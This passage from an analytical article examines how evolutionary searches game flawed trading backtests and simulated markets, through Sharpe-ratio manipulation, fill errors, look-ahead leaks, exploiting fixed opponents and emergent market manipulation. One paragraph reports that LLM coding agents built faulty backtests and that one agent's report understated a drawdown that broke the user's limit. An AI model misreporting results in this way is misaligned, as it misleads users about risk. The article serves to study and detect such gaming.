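A manager can also raise the ratio by adjusting risk to the results so far. Suppose a fund's excess returns have had a standard deviation of 15%, and it can expect a Sharpe ratio of 0.6 from now on. By Goetzmann and colleagues' formula, a fund that has averaged 14% so far should now aim for about 8%, while one that has averaged 2% should aim for about 30%, which would take heavy borrowing. If the fund has averaged a loss, the more it borrows, the better its ratio is likely to be. The neural network that Dewhurst and colleagues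 evolved takes its own profit as an input, so a network of that kind could learn such a rule if its fitness were a Sharpe ratio. *Implications of Sharpe Ratio as a Performance Measure in Multi-Period Settings* finds that managers who maximise the ratio over a short period harm their investors' long-run results.

### The manipulation-proof measure

High trading costs do not prevent this kind of gaming, according to the same four economists' 2007 article, *Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-proof Performance Measures*. They proposed a different score, which Rácz (2019), in *Comparison of Manipulation-proof Measures on Hungarian Data*, writes as

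Θ = 1/((1 − ρ)Δt) × ln( (1/T) Σ [(1 + rₜ)/(1 + r_f,ₜ)]^(1 − ρ) )

The sum runs over the T periods of the test, each Δt years long. The strategy's return in period t is rₜ, and the risk-free rate is r_f,ₜ. ρ sets how heavily the score penalises risk, and the 2007 article uses values between 2 and 4. Θ is the annual return above the risk-free rate that a riskless investment would need to get the same score.

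When ρ is 3 and the risk-free rate is zero, each month adds 1/(1 + rₜ)² to the sum, and a larger sum means a lower score. A month with a 1% gain adds 0.98 and a month with a 60% loss adds 6.25, so one such loss cancels many small gains.

Rácz explains what each feature of the formula does. A higher return in any period raises the score, so giving up a gain never helps. The score is concave, meaning that each extra gain adds less to it, so a manager can't raise it simply by borrowing more or adding risk that the market doesn't reward. Each period enters the sum separately, which removes the benefit of changing risk in response to earlier results. The power function keeps the score consistent with standard theories of how markets price risk. A manager with no special information should therefore not expect to beat the market portfolio's score by holding a different portfolio.

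Applied to the invented examples, with ρ at 3 and a risk-free rate of zero, the two measures disagree sharply:

| Returns | Sharpe ratio per period | Θ per year |
|---|---|---|
| Four quarters of 2%, 3%, 2%, 13% | 1.08 | 18.4% |
| The same, with the last gain cut to 3% | 5.00 | 9.9% |
| 36 months of 1% | infinite | 11.9% |
| 49 months of 1% and one of −60% | −0.03 | −49% |
| 99 months of 20% and one of −100% | 1.57 | minus infinity |

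The crash strategy still scores well if its record contains no crash, since no formula can penalise a loss that hasn't happened. This matters more for a genetic algorithm than for a single fund manager, because the protection applies to the score an uninformed manager should expect, while a genetic algorithm keeps the highest of thousands of scores.

A clean record can be a warning sign. Rácz describes Brown and colleagues' doubt ratio, which uses the scores at ρ = 2 and ρ = 3 to estimate the ρ at which the score would reach zero. Estimates of investors' risk aversion usually fall between 0.2 and 10. Of 1,710 hedge funds, 34 had a doubt ratio above 150, and other statistical tests flagged about 80% of those as suspicious. The crash strategy's clean record has the same score at every ρ, so its doubt ratio is infinite.

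The penalty for crash-prone returns can also be small. In *Manipulation-Proof Performance Measure and the Cost of Tail Risk*, Maillard (2017) calculates it for a monthly volatility of 6% and a ρ of 3. Volatility alone lowers the score by about 6.5 percentage points a year, and one unit of negative skewness adds only about 0.2 points, or 3%, to that deduction. The penalty grows quickly with volatility and ρ.

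### The last price

Scoring a strategy also requires a price for whatever it still holds when the test ends. If the score uses the last traded price, and the strategy's trades can move that price, the strategy can raise its own score. Suppose it holds 100 shares and the last price is 100. It buys one more share, which lifts the price to 102. The new share cost 102 and is valued at 102, so it adds nothing to the score, but the other 100 shares are now worth 200 more in total.

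This example is invented, but a genetic algorithm would find the trick easily. If the genome lists actions in order, the trick takes one mutation in the final position. The search would then favour strategies that hold as many shares as possible at the end, since the final purchase raises the value of each share.

Making every strategy sell its holdings before scoring would expose the trick, because selling 101 shares pushes the price back down. This check fails if the simulator's impact formula makes round trips profitable. Another check is to let the market run after the last trade and score the holdings again. The score could also value holdings at the volume-weighted average price. If other traders exchanged 1,000 shares at 100 in the final hour, the extra purchase would raise the average by only 0.002 and lose the trader about 1.80.

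### Fills that no trader could get

A simulator sets the time and price of each trade. If it allows a rule to use today's closing price to decide whether to buy at today's opening price, a search would find a rule that buys on every day that closes above its open, sells at the close, and never loses. Filling an order at the same close that produced the signal is a milder version of this error. Delaying the trade, as Allen and Karjalainen did, is one way to detect it.

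Programs that build their own backtests often get the order of events wrong. In *FINCosmos*, Cao, Peng and colleagues (2026) asked four coding agents (language models that write and run programs) to find market data on the web and test a share-trading strategy. Of 120 sessions, 63 passed the check that trades come after their signals, and none delivered a list of trades that reproduced its reported returns. In one session, the report gave the largest fall in the account's value as 18.96%, but the agent's own records showed 21.91%, above the user's 20% limit. These look like mistakes rather than exploits, because the agents were not running an evolutionary search and 70% of their turns hit a five-minute limit. An evolutionary search run on such a backtest would select strategies that profit from the mistake.

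Readers of a published backtest often can't tell how it filled orders. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 80 studies of trading agents built on language models. Only 47 reported their execution rules, and the same number reported trading costs.

Unrealistic fills can also change which strategy ranks first, and a genetic algorithm uses the ranking to choose parents. In *How Execution Assumptions Change Short-Horizon Sharpe Rankings*, Xue (2026) ran 12 trading policies on the same artificial price paths with different fill rules. Xue compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. Tau between the ranking with near-ideal fills and the ranking with delays and realistic costs was 0.82 in calm markets but only 0.21 in volatile ones. The uncertainty ranges are wide and overlap slightly. The effect may also be much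 smaller for a broad portfolio, because agreement in a separate comparison rose from 0.24 with two assets to 0.85 with ten. Changes in rank were related to how much a policy traded, so a search with free, instant fills would probably favour frequent trading.

A researcher can measure how much of a score comes from the fills by recording a strategy's decisions once and replaying them with a stricter fill rule, so that only the price and timing of the trades change. *Measurement Boundaries in LLM Financial Agent Evaluation* (2026) uses this method. *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents* (2026) suggests how large the effect can be. In its benchmark, the average return was 48.6% with ideal execution, 42.3% with the realistic default and 33.0% with added delays.

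Limit orders cause a subtler problem. In *MadEvolve*, Kvasiuk, Li and colleagues (2026) had language models write new versions of a Bitcoin trading program and kept the ones that scored best. Their simulator uses each minute's price range to decide whether a waiting order would have traded. On a real exchange, the price can touch an order's limit and turn back before the order reaches the front of the queue. When the search could change only how the program placed its orders, profit rose 27-fold on the 2024 data used for scoring and almost 26-fold on held-out data from 2025. The 2025 test used the same fill rule, so it can't show how much of the gain depends on that rule. Kvasiuk and colleagues call the backtest far from realistic, partly because it combines prices from several exchanges.

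### Unlimited size and free borrowing

Kvasiuk and colleagues scored their programs on profit because a program could raise its Sharpe ratio by trading only on the strongest signals and avoiding noisy periods. But if trades never move the price, scoring on profit favors programs that trade as much as the simulator allows, because doubling the size of every trade doubles the profit.

Price impact sets a limit. In *MadEvolve*, the price change per trade grows with the square root of the trade's size, so trading k times as much gives a profit of

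kF − k^1.5 I

where F is the original profit before impact and I is the original cost of impact. Say F is 100 and I is 20, so that the original strategy earns 80. Profit peaks at about 370 when the trades are 11 times as large, and at 25 times it is zero. A simulator without price impact would give that last strategy a profit of 2,500.

The same formula shows how much an evolved strategy has gained just by trading more. Kvasiuk and colleagues calculated what the original program would have earned at each evolved program's trading volume, and the evolved programs earned 1.2 to 2.9 times that amount in the held-out period. They also compared Sharpe ratios, which don't change when every trade grows by the same factor and there is no price impact. When the search could change only the program's target position size, profit in 2024 rose from $83,000 to $533,000, but trading volume rose by a slightly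 larger factor and the Sharpe ratio barely moved, from 4.81 to 4.83. Kvasiuk and colleagues attributed most of the profit gain to larger trades. In the held-out period, the Sharpe ratio rose from 3.82 to 4.45, which larger trades alone would not explain.

Free borrowing makes large positions look even better. Suppose shares return 7% a year on average and loans cost 5%. A trader with $100 who borrows $900 and buys $1,000 of shares expects to gain $70 and pay $45 in interest, a return of 25%. A simulator that charges no interest would report 70%, and the search would select strategies that borrow the maximum and hold whatever tends to rise.

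Even after interest is charged, the search still favors borrowing, because it returns 25% instead of 7%. But a 10% fall in the shares would wipe out the trader's $100. If the simulator let the account keep trading below zero, a later recovery in prices would hide this, so the test should end when the money runs out. Researchers can also double the position limit and rerun the search. If the score roughly doubles, much of it came from the limit they happened to choose.

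### Information from the future

*Look-Ahead-Freedom as Temporal Non-Interference* (Fonseca, 2026) defines look-ahead bias as using information from after a decision to make that decision. Dworkis and Huang introduced it deliberately by giving their algorithm the next day's price, and the algorithm quickly found the perfect rule. An accidental leak can help a search just as much and be much harder to notice.

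For example, a researcher might divide every price by the highest price in the file so that the inputs lie between 0 and 1. An input of 1 then occurs only at the peak, so the search would evolve a rule that sells at 1. If the researcher scales the held-out prices by their own peak, the rule will sell at the top of that period too.

A researcher can check for look-ahead by deleting all data after a chosen date and running the strategy again. Its decisions up to that date should stay the same. Suppose the strategy's input is the price divided by the highest price in the file, and the price reaches a new high of 80 in March and peaks at 100 in June. The March input is 0.8 in the full file but 1 in a file that ends in March. The strategy now sells in March, which exposes the leak. If the researcher cuts the file in July instead, the highest price is still 100, so the decisions don't change and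 the check misses the leak. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026) uses replay to check every run for look-ahead, but describes the check as a sampled test.

Fonseca warns that a backtest may still contain look-ahead even if a detector finds none. When the availability of data can depend on the data's own values, a program can confirm a leak by finding one, but no program can confirm in every case that a leak-free backtest has none.

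An alternative is to build strategies only from operations that can't read future data. In *What survives honest evaluation?* (2026), a language model searches for strategies using a fixed list of such operations, all of them audited. This would rule out the scaling trick, but the data itself can still contain information from the future. *Can We Stop the Backtest Yet?* (2026) gives several examples, including figures that a statistical agency revised later and lists of companies that leave out the ones that failed.

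Suppose a researcher tests strategies from 2005 onwards on the companies that are in an index today. Companies that collapsed since 2005 are missing, so most of the listed companies that fell sharply later recovered. A search would therefore favour strategies that buy whatever has fallen most. Deleting later prices would not reveal the problem if the list of companies stayed the same, so the researcher would have to rebuild the list as it stood on each date. When a language model writes the candidate strategies, they may also reflect information from its training about which shares did well. The safest test in that case uses prices from after the training ended.

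## What do evolved traders do to opponents who never adapt?

The programmed traders in an artificial market respond to a strategy's trades, while recorded prices do not. But if each trader follows a fixed rule, they respond the same way every day, and a genetic algorithm has thousands of days to find whatever beats those rules. Several experiments of this kind use a small auction from a programming contest.

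### The Santa Fe double auction

In 1990 and 1991, the Santa Fe Institute held a tournament for trading programs. The programs traded in a double auction, in which buyers call out bids and sellers call out asks at the same time. *Characterizing effective trading strategies* (Rust, Miller and Palmer, 1994) compares the 30 entries.

Later researchers used a simplified version with four buyers and four sellers, who each have four tokens to trade per day. Each token has a private value to its buyer, the most that buyer would pay for it, and a private cost to its seller. In each round, every trader names a price for one token. If the highest bid is at least as high as the lowest ask, those two traders exchange a token at the midpoint of their prices. In the original tournament, they could choose whether to accept the trade. A day has up to 25 rounds, enough to trade all 16 tokens, and the values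 and costs reset to the same numbers the next day.

Suppose a buyer bids 23 for a token worth 23 and the lowest ask is 7. The price is 15 and the buyer gains 8. If the buyer had bid 15 and still been the highest bidder, the price would have been 11 and the gain 12. A buyer therefore wants to bid as little as possible without being outbid.

### One learner among seven truthful traders

Chen and Yu (2011), in *Agents learned, but do we?*, let genetic programming control one of the buyers. The other seven traders were truthful, meaning that buyers always bid a token's full value and sellers always asked exactly its cost. The learner's strategies were small trees that could use the previous day's highest, lowest and average prices, bids and asks, the best bid and ask of the last round, the time left, and the values of the learner's own tokens. Each day the program drew one strategy at random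 from the population and used it until the close, and the day's profit counted towards that strategy's fitness. In each of four markets with different values and costs, Chen and Yu did 90 runs of 300 generations with a population of 10 and another 90 with a population of 50, then looked at the strategies in use during the last ten generations.

In Market 1, the learner's tokens were worth 23, 22, 12 and 7. Bidding those values earned 14.5 a day. The populations of 10 most often used a different rule, which was to bid the lowest bid recorded on the previous day. When that number was 14, the rule earned 21. Chen, Zeng and Yu, in *Co-Evolving Trading Strategies to Analyze Bounded Rationality in Double Auction Markets*, report the same runs and list everyone's values and costs, so it is possible to follow both days trade by trade. L marks the learner's purchases:

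| Trade | All truthful: bid, ask, price | Learner bids 14: bid, ask, price |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28, 1, 14.5 | 28, 1, 14.5 |
| 2 | 26, 2, 14 | 26, 2, 14 |
| 3 | 26, 4, 15 | 26, 4, 15 |
| 4 | 25, 7, 16 | 25, 7, 16 |
| 5 | L 23, 7, 15 | 23, 7, 15 |
| 6 | 23, 8, 15.5 | 17, 8, 12.5 |
| 7 | L 22, 9, 15.5 | L 14, 9, 11.5 |
| 8 | 17, 9, 13 | L 14, 9, 11.5 |
| 9 | 14, 12, 13 | L 14, 12, 13 |

A bid of 14 loses to every rival whose token is worth more, so the learner has to wait while the rivals make the first six trades. After that, nobody bids more than 14, and the sellers still have two tokens that cost 9. The learner buys both for 11.5 each and gains 11.5 and 10.5. It then pays 13 for a third token that is worth 12 to it, which reduces its total gain to 21.

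A slightly longer rule avoids that last purchase by bidding the lower of yesterday's lowest bid and the token's value, and it earns 22. Populations of 50 used rules of this kind on a quarter of the days in the final ten generations, while no strategy in the populations of 10 earned more than 21.

Chen and Yu describe the waiting buyer as a monopsonist, the only buyer left facing the sellers, but in Market 1 two rivals also bid 14 for the seventh token. The learner earned 21 only because the software settled these ties in the learner's favour. If it had lost them, both rivals would have bought at 11.5, and the learner would have bought only once, at 13, and earned 10. The advantage of waiting doesn't depend on winning ties, though, because a bid of 15, capped at the token's value, beats both rivals outright and still earns 21.

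The simple rule was also unstable, because it relied on what had happened the day before. In the populations of 10, it earned 21 on 40% of the days and only 10.5 on another 31%. A bid of 13 would earn exactly 10.5, because both rivals would then outbid the learner for the tokens that cost 9. Over all the days the learner used the rule, it earned an average of 16.4, still better than truthful bidding. According to Chen and colleagues, the rule never appeared before generation 60, and in some runs it did not appear until generation 230.

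### What waiting gains and what it costs

In Market 3, every buyer's value is above every seller's cost, and the costs are nearly all the same. The learner's best rule there was to bid the previous round's lowest ask. This bid is too low to win while any rival still wants a token, so the rivals trade all 12 of theirs first. The learner then buys its four tokens at 42 each, exactly the sellers' cost. Because its bid equals the ask, the midpoint does too, and the learner takes the entire gain from all four trades.

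Two other rules, bidding yesterday's highest ask and bidding yesterday's lowest price, gave the same result, but only if the previous day had gone the same way. The populations of 50 found nothing more profitable than the populations of 10 did, but they relied more on the last round's ask, which doesn't depend on the previous day.

Chen and Yu generalise these results into a theory of "optimal procrastination". Suppose that by waiting, a buyer can lower its bid by Δb, but the cheapest sellers have gone by then and the lowest ask is higher by Δa. Since the price is the midpoint of the two, the buyer saves

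(Δb − Δa) / 2

on the token. For the learner's first token in Market 1, the bid falls from 23 to 14 and the ask rises from 7 to 9, so waiting saves 3.5. Chen and Yu print the gain as the absolute difference between Δb and Δa. That leaves out the half and would count a harmful delay as a gain, but the idea survives the correction. In Market 3, Δa is zero, so the buyer should wait until every rival has finished.

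Market 4 is different because the sellers' costs rise in steps, and a buyer who waits until the end finds only expensive tokens. The learner still used the last round's ask more than any other rule, but some runs found better rules that bid higher and traded sooner. Chen and Yu print two that earned 16,512. Although they look different, both bid yesterday's average bid while the current token is worth more than that average, and otherwise bid the average or the last round's lowest ask, whichever is lower. Some of the better rules were lost before their runs ended. The search kept a copy of the highest-scoring strategy in each generation, but a score based on a few days of trading can be unreliable when the result depends partly on the day before.

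When supply is steep enough, the search can instead produce a buyer that overbids to trade before its rivals. Chen and Chie, in *The Schema Analysis of Emergent Bargaining Strategies in Agent-Based Double Auction Markets*, tried the same design in 20 randomly generated markets. In one of them, the four cheapest tokens cost about 65 each and the next cheapest cost 212. Each buyer would get one of the cheap tokens if everyone bid truthfully. The learner evolved a rule of bidding 29 more than its own token's value. Its tokens were worth 290, 286 and 261, so it bid 319, 315 and 290 and bought three of the four cheap tokens before its rivals could.

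The extra 29 raises the third bid to exactly the rivals' best bid of 290. The learner paid more for its first token than it would have by bidding truthfully, but it earned 278 in total, about 70% more. In this market the rival buyers bore the loss. The sellers of the learner's first two tokens received higher prices than they would have from truthful bids, but the third price did not rise because the learner only matched the rivals' bid. Chen and Chie call the strategy predatory pricing, though that term usually means selling below cost to drive out competitors. Truthful bidding was the best rule the search found in only one of the 20 markets.

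### Earlier winners that depended on their opponents

A waiting strategy had already won the Santa Fe tournament. *Toward an Agent-Based Computational Modeling of Bargaining Strategies in Double Auction Markets* (Chen, 2000) describes the winner, Kaplan's strategy, named after its author. It waits until other traders have bargained the bid and the ask close together, then takes the deal if it is profitable. It needs only its own token values, the current bid and ask, the number of tokens it has left and the time remaining. Rust and colleagues found that a simple rule of thumb like this clearly outperformed entries that used statistical forecasts, explicit optimisation or learning algorithms.

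A person wrote Kaplan's strategy, so the tournament shows that an evolutionary search isn't needed to discover that waiting can be profitable. The strategy also faced more varied opponents than seven truthful traders. But it depends on other traders to make the first offers. Chen points out that if traders could copy the winner, more and more of them would wait, leaving few offers to react to, and waiting would stop being profitable.

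Robert Axelrod met a similar problem in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. His genetic algorithm, which rediscovered tit for tat and then beat it, trained against the same eight programs for all 50 generations. Axelrod (1987) explains in *Evolving New Strategies* that he chose them from the 62 programs in his second tournament because a strategy's scores against these eight were enough to predict its score against the whole field.

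In most of the 40 runs, the population ended up behaving much like tit for tat. In 11 runs, the median strategy scored at least 450, substantially more than tit for tat's 428. These strategies defected on the first move, and sometimes on the second, and used the opponent's reaction to identify the one they could exploit, which none of the programs people had submitted could do. The early defections somewhat reduced cooperation with two of the other opponents, but the gain was larger than the loss.

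Axelrod did not call these strategies better than tit for tat. They did better against eight particular opponents in fixed proportions, but he thought they were probably not very robust elsewhere. If low-scoring opponents had become rarer over time, as they would in nature, the exploited opponent would have dwindled, along with the profit from exploiting it.

### Is it an exploit or ordinary bargaining?

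The evolved buyer's behaviour can reasonably be called ordinary bargaining. Buyers routinely offer less than the most they would pay, and patient ones wait until their competitors have left. The search maximised the buyer's profit, as intended, and Chen and Yu wanted to find out what strategies it would produce. The learner did not misrepresent its orders or break any auction rules.

In Market 1, waiting leaves the eight traders' total gain at 145 a day when the bid is capped at the token's value. The same nine tokens are traded, and they still go to the buyers who value them most. Compared with truthful bidding, waiting only shifts prices in the buyers' favor, as ordinary bargaining does. The learner gains 7.5 more, the other three buyers gain 1 more between them, and the sellers gain 8.5 less.

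The buyer's strategy can be called an exploit because the sellers never adapt. They ask exactly what a token costs them, even when the same buyer has waited until the end of the day and bought at cost for the three-hundredth time. Chen and Yu chose truthful opponents to keep the analysis simple, not because they thought traders behave that way, so the buyer may well be profiting in a way nobody meant to reward. They compare the learner's situation to the film *Groundhog Day*, in which the same day repeats and only the hero remembers.

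Both descriptions can be right, because waiting is an ordinary tactic but the size of the profit comes from the sellers' fixed rule. The waiting buyer is a success for a researcher testing whether genetic programming can work out the structure of a market, but the score of 21 and the purchase of four tokens at cost are misleading for someone building a trader for a real auction.

The rule from Market 3, which bids the lowest ask from the previous round, also shows how fragile such a profit can be. If the last remaining seller asked for more than 42 and kept asking for it, the learner would bid that price in the next round and pay it. Its success against truthful sellers is not evidence of how it would do against a seller who had noticed this. Changing the opponents is therefore a more useful test than adding more days with the same ones. The same question applies to Mizuta's artificial market,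 where the simulated traders partly follow price trends.

### When the opponents learn too

The obvious remedy is coevolution, in which a strategy's opponents evolve too. Its fitness then depends on how it does against their current strategies. An opponent that loses money to a trick has low fitness, so the search replaces it with variants that lose less, and the trick stops making money.

Axelrod tried this in ten further runs, in which the strategies in the population played each other. Cooperation fell at first because most of the random strategies did not respond to what the other player did, and the best reply to such a player is to defect. After about ten or twenty generations, a few strategies had evolved that reciprocated cooperation. They did well with each other, and the defectors could not exploit them for long. As the reciprocating strategies spread, defection lost its advantage,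 and cooperation and average scores rose again.

Coevolution doesn't always lead to stronger strategies. Phelps, McBurney and Parsons explain in *A Novel Method for Strategy Acquisition* that a population can cycle through the same strategies for ever. This can happen in rock-paper-scissors, where each choice beats one and loses to another, so no choice is best. Trading strategies can be like this too. If a population hasn't needed a defence for many generations, it may lose that defence. An old trick that reappears, which Phelps and colleagues call a "living fossil", will then work again.

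A population may also converge too early. Even if every strategy in it is the best reply to the others, a strategy the search has never tried could still beat them all, and so could one that died out because it did badly against earlier opponents. Phelps and colleagues think ordinary coevolution is especially poor at finding such strategies. If nearly all members of the population are alike, crossover has little variety to recombine.

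Chen and colleagues added coevolution to Market 1 by giving genetic programming to one, two, three or all four of the buyers, each with its own population. The sellers were always truthful. The researchers tested each number of evolving buyers with five population sizes and ran each combination 90 times, for a total of 1,800 simulations. They measured efficiency, which is the traders' combined gain as a percentage of the maximum possible.

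Efficiency was above 95% in every setup. It generally rose when the learning buyers had larger populations and fell when more of the buyers were learning. Much of this high efficiency comes from the rules of the auction, since Miller, Palmer and Rust report nearly 100% for the varied programs of the Santa Fe tournament.

The single learner's behavior suggests one reason a larger population helped. Without the cap, it buys a third token worth 12 to it and 14 to a rival. The total gain drops from 145 to 143, an efficiency of 98.6%. With the cap, which mostly appeared in larger populations, the rival gets the token and efficiency returns to 100%.

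When more buyers learned, the buyers as a group took a larger share of the gains, but the sellers lost more than the buyers gained. Chen and colleagues attribute this net loss to aggressive bidding strategies that reduced other traders' profits. The sellers could not learn to hold out for more, so adding more learning buyers mostly let the buyers exploit them more thoroughly. The experiment can't show what would happen to efficiency if everyone adapted.

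When two buyers evolved together, the second changed what the first learned. The second buyer learned to bid the previous day's highest price, and the first then usually bid its tokens' true values. The first buyer earned 17 and the second earned 35. The first could have earned 20.5 by returning to its old rule of bidding the previous day's lowest bid, but it seldom did. Chen and colleagues suggest either that 300 generations were too few, or that the old rule could become established only against truthful rivals, and the second buyer no longer bid truthfully.

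In other runs, both buyers did better at the sellers' expense. The first earned 24 and the second 37, typically by bidding the previous day's highest price or lowest bid, with the first buyer capping its bid at the token's value. These runs were more common with populations of 50 than with populations of 10. Neither buyer's fitness included the other's profit, so they were not deliberately colluding, but the sellers got the same low prices as if they had been. Populations of 10 also found the capped rule, which they had not done when there was only one learner.

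Opponents that adapt can still be predictable. In *A Comparison of Effective Trading Agents in Double Auction Markets*, Chen and Tai entered a genetic programming trader against 11 strategies from earlier research, including Kaplan's. Five of these adjusted their parameters as they traded, for example by estimating from past bids and asks how likely an offer was to succeed, but none could change the form of its rule. With a population of 50, the evolved trader started badly but finished ahead of all of them. With a population of 20, it came close to the best of the others but did not beat it on average. The evolved trader needed hundreds of trading days to reach a good level, and in some cases more than a thousand.

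## Can evolution discover market manipulation that nobody asked for?

The evolved buyers in the double auctions profited by choosing when to bid and how much. A trader whose orders move the market price can also profit by pushing the price up, waiting for other traders to follow, and selling to them. Takanobu Mizuta, who works at SPARX Asset Management in Tokyo, tested whether a genetic algorithm would discover this strategy without being told to, and in his simulation it did. He was interested in who is legally responsible when a trading program manipulates a market and its builder never meant it to, a question that matters only if such manipulation can happen.

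### How the 900 traders set the price

Mizuta's artificial market has 900 programmed traders and one share. Each programmed trader forecasts the share's return with the formula

r = [w₁ log(P_f / P) + w₂ log(P / P_past) + w₃ ε] / (w₁ + w₂ + w₃)

P is the latest price, P_f is the share's fundamental value, P_past is the price some time ago, and ε is a random number. The first term is positive when the price is below the fundamental value, which leads the trader to expect a recovery. The second is positive when the price has risen, which leads the trader to expect a further rise. The third is noise, which makes the traders disagree.

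Mizuta draws each trader's weights at random, with w₁ and w₃ between 0 and 1 and w₂, the weight on the trend, between 0 and 100.

The trader converts its forecast return into a forecast price and places an order for one share at a random price near the forecast. The order is to buy if its price is below the forecast and to sell if its price is above. When many forecasts rise, the traders' bids and asks rise too. More bids then reach the lowest ask in the order book and trade immediately, which raises the market price.

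### The search and its winner

The evolved trader joins these 900 and works through its list of 800 actions. A list's fitness is its profit at the end of the simulation, with any leftover shares valued at P_f. The search took 15 million simulations. The fitness formula has no term that explicitly rewards or penalises manipulation.

The winning list buys heavily around tick 2,000 (ticks are the simulation's time steps). The purchases raise the price, which makes the trend term in the other traders' forecasts positive, so they bid more and the price keeps climbing. The list sells from about tick 4,000 to tick 6,000.

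The profit comes from trend-followers pushing the price up further after the evolved trader buys, as an invented example shows. Suppose the evolved trader buys 100 shares at an average of 10,050, pushing the price from 10,000 to 10,100. If nobody followed, selling the shares would push the price back down to 10,000, and the trader would again average 10,050 and make nothing. But if trend-followers first carry the price up to 10,300, selling the shares pushes it down to 10,200. The trader then gets 10,250 on average and makes 200 per share. The programmed traders together lose the same amount, since they buy every share the evolved trader sells.

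The plan has several parts that are profitable only in combination, but the search didn't need to find them all at once. A random list has about 267 purchases and 267 sales, spread roughly evenly, though some lists are lopsided by chance. For any given stretch of 100 actions, the most lopsided of 10,000 random lists should have about 31 more purchases than sales. If that list's sales happen to be concentrated later, it already carries out a weak version of the plan. Each extra purchase at the right time slightly raises the price of all the later sales, so selection can strengthen the pattern one step at a time. This route is plausible, but the final list alone can't confirm that the search took it.

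### Does the winning list count as manipulation?

Japan's Financial Instruments and Exchange Act prohibits market manipulation. *Market Manipulation*, a web page from JPX, the group that runs the Tokyo Stock Exchange, describes the offence as consciously and artificially causing price changes, misleading others into thinking that natural supply and demand produced them, and taking advantage of the changes.

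Most of this description fits. The evolved trader's purchases moved the price, the programmed traders responded as they would to any other rise, and the evolved trader sold to them at the higher price. In a real market, it would be hard to show that the price was artificial, because a large buyer may have good reason to think a share is worth more. There is no such doubt in the simulation, because Mizuta set the fundamental value and the evolved trader has no information about the company.

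The word "consciously" does not fit, because a list of 800 actions has no awareness and Mizuta did not intend it to manipulate the market. He raises his legal question because the trades look like an offence yet nobody has the state of mind that the description requires.

The list also had only one way to manipulate the market, which was to buy and sell. It could not place orders and cancel them, trade with itself or spread rumours, so the experiment did not test whether a search would discover those methods if it had the means.

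### The same search without price impact

Mizuta reran the search in a market where the evolved trader's orders did not move the price. This time the best strategy bought when the price was below the fundamental value, and no manipulation appeared.

The contrast supports Mizuta's reading of the first run. If the trades in the original list had only taken advantage of a rise that was coming anyway, a search without price impact could have found them too. But manipulation could not have been profitable without price impact, so the comparison does not show what else manipulation requires.

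The scoring formula may also explain why the second search tended to buy below the fundamental value, P_f. Suppose P_f is 10,000, the price is now 9,900, and the simulation ends with the price at 9,800. Buying a share now loses 100 if the score uses the final market price, but gains 100 if it uses P_f. Mizuta's formula uses P_f, so every share bought below P_f adds to the score, even if the price never recovers. Any effective search would therefore have bought below P_f, which makes the comparison run weak evidence that a search without price impact leads to sensible value investing.

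The same formula makes the result of the run with price impact more convincing, because it rules out raising the last price to mark up leftover shares. A share bought at 10,100 and never sold counts as a loss of 100, so the trader has to find someone to pay the higher price.

If the formula values shares sold short in the same way, a trader could still exploit it by pushing the price to 10,200, selling more shares than it owns, and never buying them back. Each extra share would count as a gain of 200. In a real market, the trader would eventually have to buy those shares back, which would push the price up and reduce its profit. Requiring the evolved trader to end with no shares, long or short, would show how much of the profit remains after a complete round trip.

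A more informative comparison would keep price impact and change the other traders. If manipulation disappeared when they stopped following trends, that would show its profit depended on their trend-following. The comparison would also be more relevant to real markets, where trades always move prices to some extent but the amount of trend-following varies.

### Traders who are easy to lead

The weights in the forecasting formula make the programmed traders very responsive to trends. A trader with average weights has w₁ = 0.5, w₂ = 50 and w₃ = 0.5. Suppose the price has just risen 1%, from its fundamental value of 10,000 to 10,100. Leaving out the noise, the trader's forecast is

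(0.5 × −1% + 50 × 1%) / 51 = 0.97%

The trader expects the price to rise again by almost as much, although the share is already overpriced. If w₂ had the same range as the other weights, its average would be 0.5, the two terms would cancel, and the trader would expect no price change.

Only four or five of the 900 traders give the fundamental value more weight than the trend, which is too few to hold the price down by selling when it gets too high.

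A term's influence depends on both its weight and the size of the quantity being weighted. In a quiet market, the recent price change is close to zero, so the trend term is small even with a weight of 50, and the noise may matter more. A small push to the price is enough to change this. If the noise is typically around 3%, then with average weights, a price rise of only 0.03% gives the trend term as much influence as the noise. On a share priced at 10,000, that is a rise of 3, compared with 300 if the weights were equal.

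Including strong trend-following can be reasonable, because real traders chase rising prices and simulated markets without it tend to look too calm. But it also makes it unusually easy to start a trend, and Mizuta's result covers only one setting. Repeating the search with maximum trend weights of 1, 3, 10 and 30 would show where manipulation becomes profitable. If it were profitable only at weights near 100, the finding would mostly concern an extreme market.

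Like the truthful sellers in Chen and Yu's auction, the programmed traders never learn from their losses. Real traders who lost money by chasing a sudden rise might chase the next one less eagerly or sell earlier.

The evolved trader faces few restrictions. Only the length of the list limits its position, so it could buy 800 shares, nearly one for each programmed trader. It doesn't have to borrow money or satisfy a broker if the price falls before it can sell. These freedoms matter for a strategy that builds up a large holding before it earns a profit. A limit of, say, 50 shares might prevent the trader from starting a trend.

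### One search and one set of random numbers

Mizuta ran the search only once with price impact. Another run with a different starting population might have ended with another strategy. If only one search in 20 found manipulation, a single run would still have a 5% chance of finding it, so we can't tell from one success whether the outcome is common or fairly rare. Repeating such a long search takes a lot of time, but even ten runs would have been informative.

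The simulated market also used the same random numbers every time, so every list faced the same conditions. Any difference in profit between two lists therefore came from their actions, and a poor list couldn't rank first just because it was tested in a favourable market. Drawing new random numbers for each test would have made the scores noisier. Averaging each list's profit over 20 markets would have reduced that noise, but would have required 300 million simulations.

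The disadvantage is that the search can fit the random numbers. Suppose chance leaves few sell orders in the book around tick 2,000, so a purchase moves the price more than usual. Lists that buy at that moment will score well, and the search will keep them. The winning list can therefore benefit from accidents that no trader could have known about in advance. This resembles overfitting a backtest, except that the simulated market still reacts to the trades.

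The list also can't adjust to what happens. If the price didn't rise after the purchases, the trades would still happen at the same ticks, so testing the list on new data would make little sense.

Someone could still run a limited test by replaying the winning list in the same artificial market with 1,000 different sets of random numbers, which would take a tiny fraction of the computation used in the original search. If the trick works because trend-followers are easy to lead, buying heavily around tick 2,000 and selling between 4,000 and 6,000 should usually make money. If the profit vanished in most of the new markets, the list must have depended on chance events in the original one. Zhou and colleagues tested their evolved trader, which does respond to prices, on 20 sets of random numbers in a different kind of market, and it made a profit on every one.

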